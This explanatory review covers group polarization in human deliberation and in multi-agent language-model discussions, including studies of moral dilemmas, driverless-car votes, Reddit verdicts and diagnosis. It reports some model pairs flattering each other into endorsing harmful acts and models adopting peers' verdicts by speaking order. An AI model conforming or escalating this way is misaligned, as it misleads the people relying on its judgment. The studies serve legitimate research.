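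Even so, the figure doesn't show that 27 percent of juries reached a verdict nobody endorsed. It includes awards that only matched the highest amount a juror had named before deliberation, as well as awards that exceeded it. Jurors may also have come to endorse the higher award during deliberation.

The jurors also rated how severely defendants deserved punishment, on a scale from 0 to 8. Juries whose members started out severe became more severe, and those whose members started out lenient became more lenient, which is the usual pattern of group polarization. For the dollar awards, the researchers propose an additional cause, which is that arguments for a higher award have an advantage over arguments for a lower one. The dollar scale also has no upper limit, whereas a juror who starts at 8 on the punishment scale cannot go any higher.

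### Liberals and conservatives in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, and screened them to make sure they fitted their city's political leaning. Five groups in each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and were told to reach a consensus if possible. Each participant also gave an anonymous opinion before and after the discussion.

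The liberal groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservative groups became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. The anonymous answers shifted too, so the participants had come to endorse more extreme positions and were not merely going along with the group in public. However, the study had no mixed groups, so it can't show how much of the change was due to like-mindedness and how much to the instruction to seek consensus.

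### New arguments

Persuasive arguments theory attributes the shift to what people learn from one another. Members who lean the same way often have different reasons, so each hears new ones during discussion. Suppose each person's opinion is the number of arguments they know for a proposal minus the number they know against it.

| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A, B | X | +1 |
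| Member 2 | C, D | X | +1 |
| Member 3 | E, F | X | +1 |
| Everyone after discussion | A, B, C, D, E, F | X | +5 |

All three members start at +1 and end at +5. The shift depends on who knows what as well as on which way the group leans. If they had all known the same three arguments, the discussion would have changed nothing. If they had shared both arguments in favor and each had known a different argument against, each would still have started at +1, but the group would have changed sides, ending at 2 − 3 = −1. The theory therefore predicts polarization only when the less widely known arguments mostly favor the side the group already prefers.

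The 1984 experiment tested this by varying the number of arguments and how persuasive they were, and both affected the shift. The depolarization experiments also support the theory. If it is right, opposing subgroups should move closer together when they exchange reasons, and they did. They moved less on popular topics, which fits the theory if people had already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

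### Comparison with others

Social comparison theory holds that people care how their position compares with other people's. It works in three steps.

1. One side of the issue carries more prestige in the group. Among business students, for example, it might be boldness.
2. Each member believes that they are at least as bold as most of the others.
3. In discussion, some members find that others are bolder than they expected, and they move further in that direction to keep or improve their standing.

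If comparison with other members causes the shift, learning their positions should be enough to produce it, without any new arguments. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* derives from this the prediction that opposed subgroups within a group should each move further toward their own pole, but they did not. That result counts against comparison as the main cause in such groups, but not against a smaller role for it elsewhere.

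In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Isenberg compared the two theories by combining results from 21 articles published between 1974 and 1982. The average correlation with the shift was 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. Isenberg concluded that both contribute and that arguments usually have the larger effect. The difference between the two figures is only a rough measure of their relative importance, because it depends on how strongly each experimenter varied the arguments or the information about other people's positions.

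The effects of arguments and social comparison are also hard to separate, since an argument for a position reveals that the speaker holds it. According to *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, arguments alone adequately explain the shift. The article responds to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who suggested in 1977 that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make shifting easier.

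### Identification with the group

A third explanation, developed by the psychologist John Turner and colleagues, is that people conform to what they see as their own group's typical position. This is the position that best combines closeness to fellow members with distance from outsiders, so it may differ from the group's average, and a rival group can shift it.

Suppose four members stand at 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The members at 7 and 8 are equally central, since each is an average of 1.33 points from the other three. If a rival group stands at 2.5, the member at 8 is 5.5 points from the rivals and the member at 7 is 4.5 points away. Dividing each member's distance from the rivals by the average distance from the other members gives 4.1 for the position at 8 and 3.4 for the position at 7, so 8 is the more typical position. Members who want to fit in will move toward 8, although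 the group's average is 7.5. If the rival group stood at 10 instead, the typical position would be 7, and conformity would make the group more moderate.

This could help explain why the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs moved apart without meeting. Liberals and conservatives know where the other side stands on politically charged issues, so the rival group can influence them even when it is absent. The Colorado study did not test this explanation against the others.

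### Easier majorities among extreme members

The explanations so far cover why individuals might change their views, but not what a particular group will agree on when its members start with different views. In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) propose that extreme members often find it easier to form a majority because people may need to settle on a number, such as the size of a bet, while debating something else, such as how likely the bet is to win.

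Suppose three people would bet $0, $3.50 and $7 on the same team. The middle bettor is equally far from the other two in dollars. But a cautious bettor raises a bet slowly at first and then faster as the chance of winning grows. In the model, the best bet for someone who puts the chance of winning at p is

w = (2p − 1) / (8αp(1 − p)),

where α measures dislike of risk. With the value of α that the researchers use to illustrate the formula, the three bets correspond to estimated chances of about 50, 70 and 80 percent. In a discussion about the team's chances, the middle bettor is therefore 20 points from the most cautious member and only 10 from the boldest. The two closest members agree first, halfway between their bets at $5.25, and the third then joins them. The group's bet is higher than its original average of $3.50, even though nobody is more stubborn or more persuasive than anybody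 else.

*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (Gabbay, 2019) reports a test of this idea using bets of up to $7 on American football games. Bettors predicted whether the favorite would win by more than a stated number of points, which bookmakers choose so that either bet is about equally likely to pay off. Each group had three members, who all backed the favorite or all backed the underdog. Of the 198 groups, 169 agreed on a single bet. Groups that backed the favorite raised their bets, but groups that backed the underdog showed no systematic increase. For the favorite groups, the increase was greater when the original bets were further apart. It was also greater when all three members could communicate directly instead of only through the middle bettor.

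Standard theories predict an increase in both kinds of group, since both were like-minded and could exchange new arguments. Gabbay and his co-authors think the participants discussed the simpler question of which team would win. People who back the favorite all expect it to win, so their opinions are bunched at the bold end. People who back the underdog may disagree about who will win, because they can win the bet even if the underdog loses narrowly. Their opinions are more evenly spaced, and the middle bettor is about as likely to side with the cautious member as with the bold one.

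The model matched both the size and the direction of the shifts. A defender of comparison theory could reply that football fans admire large bets on favorites but not on underdogs, though the theory does not predict this. The result also comes from only one kind of bet. The explanation applies only when a group debates a quantity that rises more and more slowly as the decision becomes more extreme.

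### When the shift is rational

A group's shift toward an extreme can be justified when its members have separate evidence, as in multiplicative pooling. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) measures the strength of an argument by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of encountering the argument if the claim is true divided by the probability of encountering it if the claim is false.

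In the earlier example with three members, suppose everyone starts at even odds, the arguments are independent, and each argument has a likelihood ratio of 2 if it is in favor and ½ if it is against. Before the discussion, each member knows two arguments in favor and one against, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. After the discussion, everyone knows six arguments in favor and one against, so the odds are 2⁶ × ½ = 32 to 1, or 97 percent. All three members are right to become much more extreme. Averaging their opinions would have left them at 67 percent.

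This defense fails if the members count the same evidence more than once. Suppose all three have read the same report and know the same three arguments. After discussion, they should still be 67 percent confident. But if each treats the other two opinions as independent evidence, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If they repeat the mistake in a second round, the odds become 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 1, or 99.8 percent, although nobody has learned anything new. Copies of one language model could easily make the same mistake.

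Brauer found that people's attitudes became more extreme when they expressed them repeatedly, and that this effect was stronger when group members reused one another's arguments. Hearing someone else repeat an argument may provide a little evidence, since it shows that another person found it convincing, but it should count for much less than hearing a new one.

Selective reporting can also mislead a group, even without double counting. Suppose each member knows two arguments in favor and one against, all different from the others' arguments. If they shared everything, they would have six arguments in favor and three against, with odds of 8 to 1. If they mention only the arguments in favor, each member will know all six of those but only one against, and will reach odds of 32 to 1. A careful listener would allow for the arguments that nobody mentioned.

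The Bayesian defense also has trouble explaining shifts whose direction group members could have predicted, because rational people would already have adjusted their views. People learn something when they are surprised to find that everyone in the room agrees with them, but a liberal in Boulder who sits down with other liberals learns much less, because they should have expected agreement. If such groups still regularly shift in the same direction, their members are probably giving too much weight to one another's agreement or hearing a one-sided selection of arguments. The defense is also harder to apply to damage awards, because there may be no true figure for the evidence to support.

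### When groups do not polarize

Deliberative Polls are the largest body of evidence against the idea that discussion always makes groups more extreme. In these events, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 such polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Because each group discussed several issues, this gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They measured polarization as

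P = (average after − average before) × S,

where opinions run from 0 to 1, and S is +1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A positive P means that the group moved further in the direction it already leaned.

P was positive in only 45.4 percent of cases, and its average was −0.022, a slight move toward the middle. A group of 20 would produce about the same figure if five members each moved 0.1 toward the other side. The average participant's answer changed by 0.203, about a fifth of the whole scale, but these changes mostly canceled out or went in directions unrelated to the group's original leaning.

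The news site Colorado Politics (2026) reports an example of moderation from one of Fishkin's events. Support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 percent after they learned in the discussions that these immigrants pay significant taxes and commit few crimes. Persuasive arguments theory can explain this shift as easily as it explains polarization, because most of the new information favored the side the Republicans had opposed.

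Luskin and his co-authors point to several features of the polls that could prevent polarization. The groups don't have to reach a decision or a consensus. Moderators discourage participants from announcing which policy they prefer and encourage them to discuss consequences instead. Participants give their opinions in anonymous questionnaires, with no votes or shows of hands. Random selection and assignment to groups bring together people who disagree. The polls combine all these features, so their results don't show which ones matter most.

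The results also differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Gabbay and his co-authors define group polarization only for groups whose members all start on the same side, as in the Colorado study. Most groups in a Deliberative Poll are mixed, and the formula above includes them unless their average is exactly neutral. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Sunstein (2000) accepts that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims.

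Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, cite recent work suggesting that even like-minded groups can become less extreme when the discussion has the right structure. Their own project tried to add missing opinions to a student assembly on campus sustainability. They used a language model to generate imaginary people with other interests, such as the owner of a small local business, based on the discussion as it happened. The 19 delegates said that this helped them talk about perspectives they had overlooked, and some groups added questions about costs to small businesses. But the assembly had no comparison group, and the delegates had also spent the day in other discussions, so the study does not show whether the tool itself made them less extreme.

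## Tests for group polarization among language models

Experiments on whether groups of language models become more extreme after discussion have given conflicting results. In the test closest to the original human studies, the agents compromised. In studies of moral dilemmas, groups moved well away from the answers their members gave alone. However, some of those shifts were not group polarization, because they were not in the direction the group already leaned.

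### A simulation of the Moscovici and Zavalloni experiment

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a version of the French student experiment. Four agents running the same model started with assigned ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. Their average was therefore +1.5, and polarization would raise it. The agents discussed one question until they agreed, then each gave an individual rating. The researchers screened seven models and kept three: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B. They tested each in eight configurations with different prompt wording.

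Across the 24 configurations, the average rating moved by −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the configurations are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.15. The French students had polarized by 0.28 and 0.48 points, so effects that large are unlikely in this setup.

The researchers then repeated each run, adding to every agent's profile one sentence based on a theory of why groups do or don't polarize.

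| Added instruction | Change in the shift | Speaking turns per run (2.5 without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid holding the group up | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| Agree more easily with new arguments | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Say what you think instead of settling in the middle | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Treat the question as one of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Care about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |

Only the first of the five instructions, which encourages conformity, had an established effect, meaning that its 90 percent interval lay entirely on the predicted side of zero. Even that result is tentative, because if none of the instructions had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23 percent chance that at least one would meet this criterion.

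Liu and colleagues read the results as compromise. In 21 of the 24 runs without an added instruction, the final group average was between 1 and 2, and so were 69 percent of the individual ratings. Agents told to say what they thought spoke roughly two and a half times as much, but their ratings ended near the same middle. The models' own opinion may instead have been close to this range already, and they may have drifted back to it from the ratings they had been given. The experiment cannot rule this out because the agents never gave a rating of their own before the discussion.

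### Higher ratings for harmful acts

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) let six models form their own opinions: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and QwQ. Each rated decisions in moral dilemmas from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the solo condition, a model answered alone. In the group condition, two or three copies of a model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then gave a final rating, having been told that the others would not see it.

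Groups gave higher ratings than lone agents to direct harm for a greater benefit, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 in these dilemmas. If a lone agent had a 20 percent chance of rating an act above 4, discussion would raise that chance to about 31 percent. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, did not change significantly. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, whose odds rose about fivefold, and smallest for GPT-4.1, for which it was significant only in groups of three.

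One printed discussion concerns a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for lethal experiments or lose both. The first agent rated handing over one child 2, and the second rated it 3. Each praised the other's reasoning and raised its own rating, until both had reached 6. The first agent then gave a 7 in private. The pair had moved outside its starting range, and at least one member fully endorsed the new position. This shift was not group polarization, which would have moved the agents toward 1 because both started below the neutral point of 4.

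The shift toward accepting harm is therefore a different kind of effect, because its direction does not depend on where the group begins. Human groups show a similar shift, which one recent study attributes to greater attention to consequences. The pattern varied among the models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best results, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more favorable to some actions with the worst results. The evidence on impartiality is hard to interpret because Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their table lists negative group-minus-solo differences on that measure for five of the six models.

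The design also leaves open how much of the shift came from having a partner. A solo agent answered once, whereas an agent in a group wrote several long responses and then reflected on them. A solo agent that reconsidered its own answer as many times might have shifted in the same direction.

### Group decisions about driverless cars

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 dilemmas of this kind to five models: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek. Each model first voted privately. If the models disagreed, they saw one another's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. The first votes were unanimous in 364 dilemmas, and the models reached unanimity through debate in 583 of the other 636.

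The researchers measured how much each attribute, such as being human or being young, affected the chance of being spared, and compared these effects with those in the human data. The average distance from human preferences was 0.209 for the private votes and 0.315 for the group decisions. The biggest change was in the preference for sparing humans over animals. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always sparing humans, the five models started between 0.14 and 1.00, with an average of 0.61. After the debate, all five were at 0.95 or higher, which fits the definition of group polarization.

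Some of this effect, which Todorov and colleagues call "debate-induced extremization", would occur without any debate. Suppose that in every dilemma, three of the five models vote to spare the humans and two vote against it. Then 60 percent of the individual votes favor humans, but the majority favors them 100 percent of the time. The study compares group decisions with the pooled individual votes rather than with the majority vote, so its figures combine the effect of discussion with the effect of settling on one answer.

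Many of the vote changes came from models in the minority joining the majority. The odds that a model would change its vote were about 27 times as high if it began in the minority. But GPT-4.1 mini began in the minority in 16.0 percent of dilemmas and changed its vote in 25.4 percent, so in at least 9.4 percent it left the original majority. The models did not vote privately again after the debate, so the study does not show whether they endorsed the group's decisions.

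On age and gender, the group decisions were closer to human preferences than the private votes were. The researchers decline to call the group decisions on the other attributes morally worse, since the human data show what people chose on average, not what was right.

### Who speaks first

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, tested how the format of a discussion affects moral verdicts. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones on which commenters disagreed most. For each post, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could blame the poster, the other people involved, everyone or nobody, or ask for more information.

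In the first format, two models answered simultaneously, read each other's reasons if they disagreed, and answered again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 46.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

All the percentages are shares of the 1,000 dilemmas, but a model had a chance to change its verdict only when the pair disagreed. When Gemini and GPT-4.1 disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict about 89 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 1 percent. Being asked again is unlikely to explain all of Gemini's changes. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, which used a different kind of question, GPT-4o changed only 37 percent of its disputed answers when it reconsidered alone.

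In the second format, the models answered in turn, and GPT-4.1 no longer seemed resistant to influence. It and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, but only about 40 percent of the time when the order was reversed. Each verdict that GPT-4.1 had already seen in the same round multiplied its odds of giving that verdict by 8.7, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.05 for Claude. But once GPT-4.1 had given a verdict, it was also the most likely of the three to repeat it in the next round.

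These verdicts do not lie on a single scale, so the results cannot show that a group became more extreme, but they do show that its conclusion can depend on the speaking order. Groups of all three models cleared the poster in more than 70 percent of discussions when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but the effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. An operator who saw only the final verdicts could mistake the first speaker's opinion for the result of deliberation.

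### A group bias that first answers do not reveal

A group can also favor an option that its members showed no preference for at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. The program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of letters. Both gain points if their choices match and lose points if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five games and does not know that it belongs to a larger population.

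The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the whole population settled on one name without being asked to. Some names won much more often than others. With a list of ten names, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 already favored some names in their first choices. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no statistically detectable preference in their first choices, but their populations still settled on particular names more often.

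To find the cause, the researchers shortened the list to two names. In one test with the letters M and Q, the bias arose in three steps.

1. In the first game, agents showed no significant preference for either letter.
2. In the second, agents whose first choice had matched their partner's almost always repeated it (99.4 percent), and the others almost always switched (97.3 percent). Neither letter gained an advantage.
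3. In the third, the agents' reactions to their memories were lopsided. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time.

The favored letter then appeared in more successful games, which made agents more likely to choose it again.

The claim that individual agents lack such a bias is true of their first choices, when they had no memory, but the lopsided reaction in step 3 is a property of the individual model. A tester could have found it by showing a single agent both versions of the history. Tests of lone agents can miss a group bias if they cover only situations that arise before the group interacts.

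Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original team answers that the influence of training data does not rule out genuinely emergent group behavior. The objection is stronger against the finding that populations agree on a name than against the collective bias, since knowledge of how coordination games work gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. It also has less force against the polarization test by Liu and colleagues, because models that were reciting the psychology literature should have polarized.

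### Simulated foreign-policy groups

Researchers can also test simulated groups by comparing them directly with human ones. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* recreates experiments by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues on three biases in foreign-policy decisions: people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, suspect hostile intent when an incident causes deaths, and think less of a proposal if an adversary wrote it. The simulation used GPT-4o agents with personas based on survey answers. Some formed groups of equals, and others advised a leader who made the decision.

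Three biases and two kinds of group gave six comparisons. The human and simulated effects had the same direction in five of them, and in four they also matched on statistical significance. They differed in direction only for the adversary's proposal in groups with a leader. If each match in direction were a coin flip, at least five of the six would match about 11 percent of the time, so this is modest evidence that the simulation works.

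These comparisons are also weak evidence about polarization because they measure how a group responds to a change in the scenario, and a simulation could reproduce that response even if discussion had no effect on its members. In the transcripts, discussion often seems to have had little effect. One group had to choose between saving 200 lives for certain and a one-third chance of saving 600. Four agents with cautious personas chose the certain option, one with a bolder persona chose the gamble, and all five kept their positions through seven rounds.

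The simulated groups also differed from human groups in how much their members disagreed at the end. The table gives the average variance of final answers within groups of equals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Human groups | Simulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gains or losses | 0.130 | 0.203 |
| Hostile intent | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Adversary's proposal | 0.042 | 0.013 |

Human members who believed their group was unanimous reported the group's answer instead of their own, which may hide some private disagreement. The simulated agents all answered individually, so on the last two tasks the real gap may be wider than the table shows.

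### Why the results differ

| Study | Starting opinions | Possible answers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Assigned ratings | −3 to +3 | Four copies of a model |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | The model's own | 1 to 7 | Two or three copies |
| Todorov and colleagues | The models' own | Two options | Five different models |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | The models' own | Five verdicts | Two or three different models |
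| Flint Ashery and colleagues | None assigned | Two or more names | 24 copies |
| *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* | Shaped by personas | Policy choices and ratings | GPT-4o agents with different personas |

Assigned opinions may explain the lack of polarization in the first study. An agent that is given a rating of 3 is not given the reasons someone might have for holding that view. Four copies of one model also mostly know the same arguments, so persuasive arguments theory would predict little or no shift. Keshmirian and colleagues did not test assigned starting positions, but they suggest that these could strengthen or weaken the shift they found. Personas may have a similar effect to assigned ratings if they give agents a character to maintain.

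The range of possible answers also affects whether agents can compromise. Agents that start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 can settle on a value in between, but agents with only two options can reach unanimity only if one side adopts the other's answer. This helps explain the extreme decisions about driverless cars, but not the rise in ratings for harmful acts, where the agents had a seven-point scale and could have compromised.

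Those agents also had to keep talking after they agreed. In the wartime dilemma, both agents had reached a rating of 5 by the fifth message, but they exchanged seven more messages and moved to 6. In the polarization test, discussion ended when the agents agreed, after an average of only 2.5 speaking turns. Length alone is not enough to produce polarization, though, since the agents who took 6.2 turns did not polarize either.

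The studies disagree partly because they used different models. The moral studies included none of the three models in the polarization test. Models also differ widely within a single experiment. In the driverless-car debates, Qwen changed its vote in 34.4 percent of dilemmas and Grok in 10.1 percent. Newer models have since replaced those in the moral studies, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

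Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. One version of the agents' profiles in the polarization test gave an average shift of −0.44, compared with −0.09 overall. Sachdeva and van Nuenen originally told models not to change their verdict merely to reach consensus. When they instead asked for a balance between consensus and correctness, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and 18 times as often against Gemini. But agreement between GPT-4.1 and Claude rose only from 90.6 to 93.8 percent. Models sometimes adopted each other's verdicts at the same moment, so they still disagreed.

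### What an adequate test would need

None of these studies both collected private answers before and after discussion and included a control group that answered again without peers. A better test could work like this.

1. Ask each agent for its own opinion several times, in private, to measure how much its answers vary by chance.
2. Form groups that lean clearly to one side but still have room to move further. Include groups that lean each way, so that a general drift in one direction does not look like polarization.
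3. Let some groups discuss the question. Have the other agents reconsider it alone for the same number of rounds, with only their own earlier answers to read.
4. Ask every agent the original question again, in the same words, and tell it that no other agent will see the answer.

The effect of discussion on polarization is then

D = S × (change with discussion − change without it),

where S is +1 or −1 depending on which way the group leaned at the start, as in the formula for Deliberative Polls. Suppose agents on a scale from 1 to 7 begin with an average of 5.0. They end at 5.6 after a discussion, but agents that reconsider alone end at 5.4. Discussion then accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.6-point rise.

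GPT-4.1 gave two sets of first-round answers to the same Reddit dilemmas, before seeing any other verdict. It cleared the poster 78.8 percent of the time in one set and 84.9 percent in the other. A study without a control could easily mistake chance variation of this size for an effect of discussion.

The final private question is complicated by the fact that a language model, unlike a person, retains a discussion only if the transcript is in its prompt. If the tester removes the transcript, the model will tend to repeat its original answer, but if the transcript stays, the answer may reflect the text more than any settled opinion. The agents in the control group should therefore see a record of their own reasoning that is about as long as the transcript. A third group could see the other agents' ratings without their arguments, which would help separate the effects of social comparison and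 persuasion.

When a group must choose between options, the right baseline for its choice is a majority vote on the members' first private answers. Otherwise the test will count the ordinary effect of majority rule as polarization.

The test would also have to cover several models, questions and prompt wordings, with enough runs to detect a realistic effect. If results vary as much as they did for Liu and colleagues, a study needs about 31 configurations for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.28 points, the smaller of the two shifts in the French experiment. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points would take about 250, and random variation in the control group would raise both numbers.

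## When discussion carries agents outside their starting opinions

In the wartime dilemma from the previous section, two agents began with ratings of 2 and 3 and ended at 6. The best-known mathematical models of discussion treat it as repeated averaging, which could only have produced a rating between 2 and 3. A group that leaves its starting range must therefore be doing something these models omit.

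### Repeated averaging

The social psychologist John French proposed an early version of the averaging model, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized it in 1974. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, write the rule as

xᵢ(k+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k).

Here xᵢ(k) is agent i's opinion in round k, such as the probability it gives to a diagnosis. The weight wᵢⱼ is agent j's influence on agent i, and wᵢᵢ is the weight agent i gives to its own previous opinion. The sum runs over all agents j. No weight is negative, and the weights each agent gives add up to 1, so every new opinion is a weighted average of the old ones.

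In the 1990s, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed a version in which agents hold on to their first opinions:

xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0).

Here λᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open agent i is to influence, and xᵢ(0) is its opinion before the discussion. An agent with λᵢ = 1 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with λᵢ = 0 keeps its initial opinion.

Suppose three agents assign probabilities of 40, 50 and 60 percent to a diagnosis. Agent 1 reads Agent 3's answer, Agent 2 reads Agent 1's, and Agent 3 reads Agent 2's. Each gives equal weight to its own last opinion and the one it reads.

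| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50% |

The agents converge on 50 percent. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with λ = 0.8, they move closer together but settle at about 48, 49 and 53 percent.

Repeated averaging can never take a group outside its starting range, whatever the weights.

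1. If M is the highest opinion in round k, then xᵢ(k+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) ≤ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ M = M, and by the same argument no new opinion is below the lowest old one.
2. Each round's opinions therefore lie within the previous round's range, and so within the starting range.

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule only adds the agents' starting opinions to the average, so the result still lies within the range of those opinions. When there are several possible answers, the proof applies to each answer's probability separately.

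Who reads whom can still change where in the range the group ends. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe three agents in a line, each of which averages all the opinions it sees, including its own. The middle agent sees both others, and its starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the final agreement, compared with 2/7 for each of theirs. If the middle agent starts at 60 percent and the others at 40 and 50, they agree on about 51 percent.

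### A pull that the first answers do not show

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose that each agent also moves toward a fixed opinion of its own, which its first answer need not reveal. They call this opinion the agent's anchor. Their rule is

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + α Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)) + βᵢ (bᵢ − xᵢ(k)).

The sum covers only the agents whose answers agent i reads. The number α sets how far the agent moves toward those answers, bᵢ is its anchor, and βᵢ sets how far it moves toward the anchor. If βᵢ is 0, only the averaging remains.

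Suppose the three agents in the ring all have an anchor of 90 percent, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 57% | 64% |
| 2 | 72% | 71% | 68% |
| 5 | 83% | 83% | 83% |

After two rounds, every agent's opinion is above the highest starting opinion, and the group keeps rising toward 90 percent. By round 5, all the agents give 83 percent, an answer none of them would have given at the start. Such a shift also counts as group polarization only if the anchor lies on the side the group already favored.

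The range proof still holds if the anchors count as opinions. In this example, each new opinion is 20 percent the agent's old opinion, 50 percent its neighbor's and 30 percent the anchor, so it cannot leave the range that covers the starting opinions and the anchors. This is a Friedkin-Johnsen rule with the anchor in place of the agent's starting opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo already allow for this in their tutorial, where an agent's fixed opinion, or "prejudice", may come from personal experience or the media and differ from its first stated view. The attempt to estimate such an opinion from the record of a discussion among language models is new.

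To do this, Pokharel and Dantu look for the values of α, β and b that best reproduce the changes from round to round. The calculation yields β and the product of β and b, so they divide the product by β to find the anchor, b. The result is unreliable when β is small. If the product is 0.045, a β of 0.05 puts the anchor at 90 percent, but a β of 0.06 puts it at 75 percent.

The model also implies that discussion may not cause the shift. If the three agents in the example only reconsidered their own answers, without reading the others', the anchor would still pull them to about 82, 83 and 85 percent after five rounds.

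### The diagnosis experiment

Pokharel and Dantu tested the model on medical diagnosis with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Three copies of the same language model read a list of symptoms. Each named the five most likely of 42 diseases, gave a probability for each, and explained its first choice. In each of five further rounds, every agent read its own last answer and that of one neighbor in a ring, then answered again. With ten cases and three random seeds per case, there were 30 discussions per language model.

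In one discussion about a case of COVID, Llama's probability for the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting figure. The table shows how often at least one agent, in any later round, gave the correct answer a probability more than 0.10 above the highest starting figure.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions that rose more than 0.10 past the range | 77% | 23% | 27% |
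| Average rise past the range | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Held-out fit, DeGroot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Held-out fit, Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Held-out fit, hidden anchor | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| Cases in which the anchor model fit best | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Final answer correct | 43% | 57% | 57% |

The held-out fits test whether the estimated anchors carry over to new discussions. The researchers fitted each rule to two of the three discussions of a case and used it to predict the round-to-round changes in the third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the rule did no better than predicting the average change every time, and a negative score means it did worse. The test is needed because the anchor model has more parameters than the others, so it would fit the discussions used to estimate it better even if anchors did not exist.

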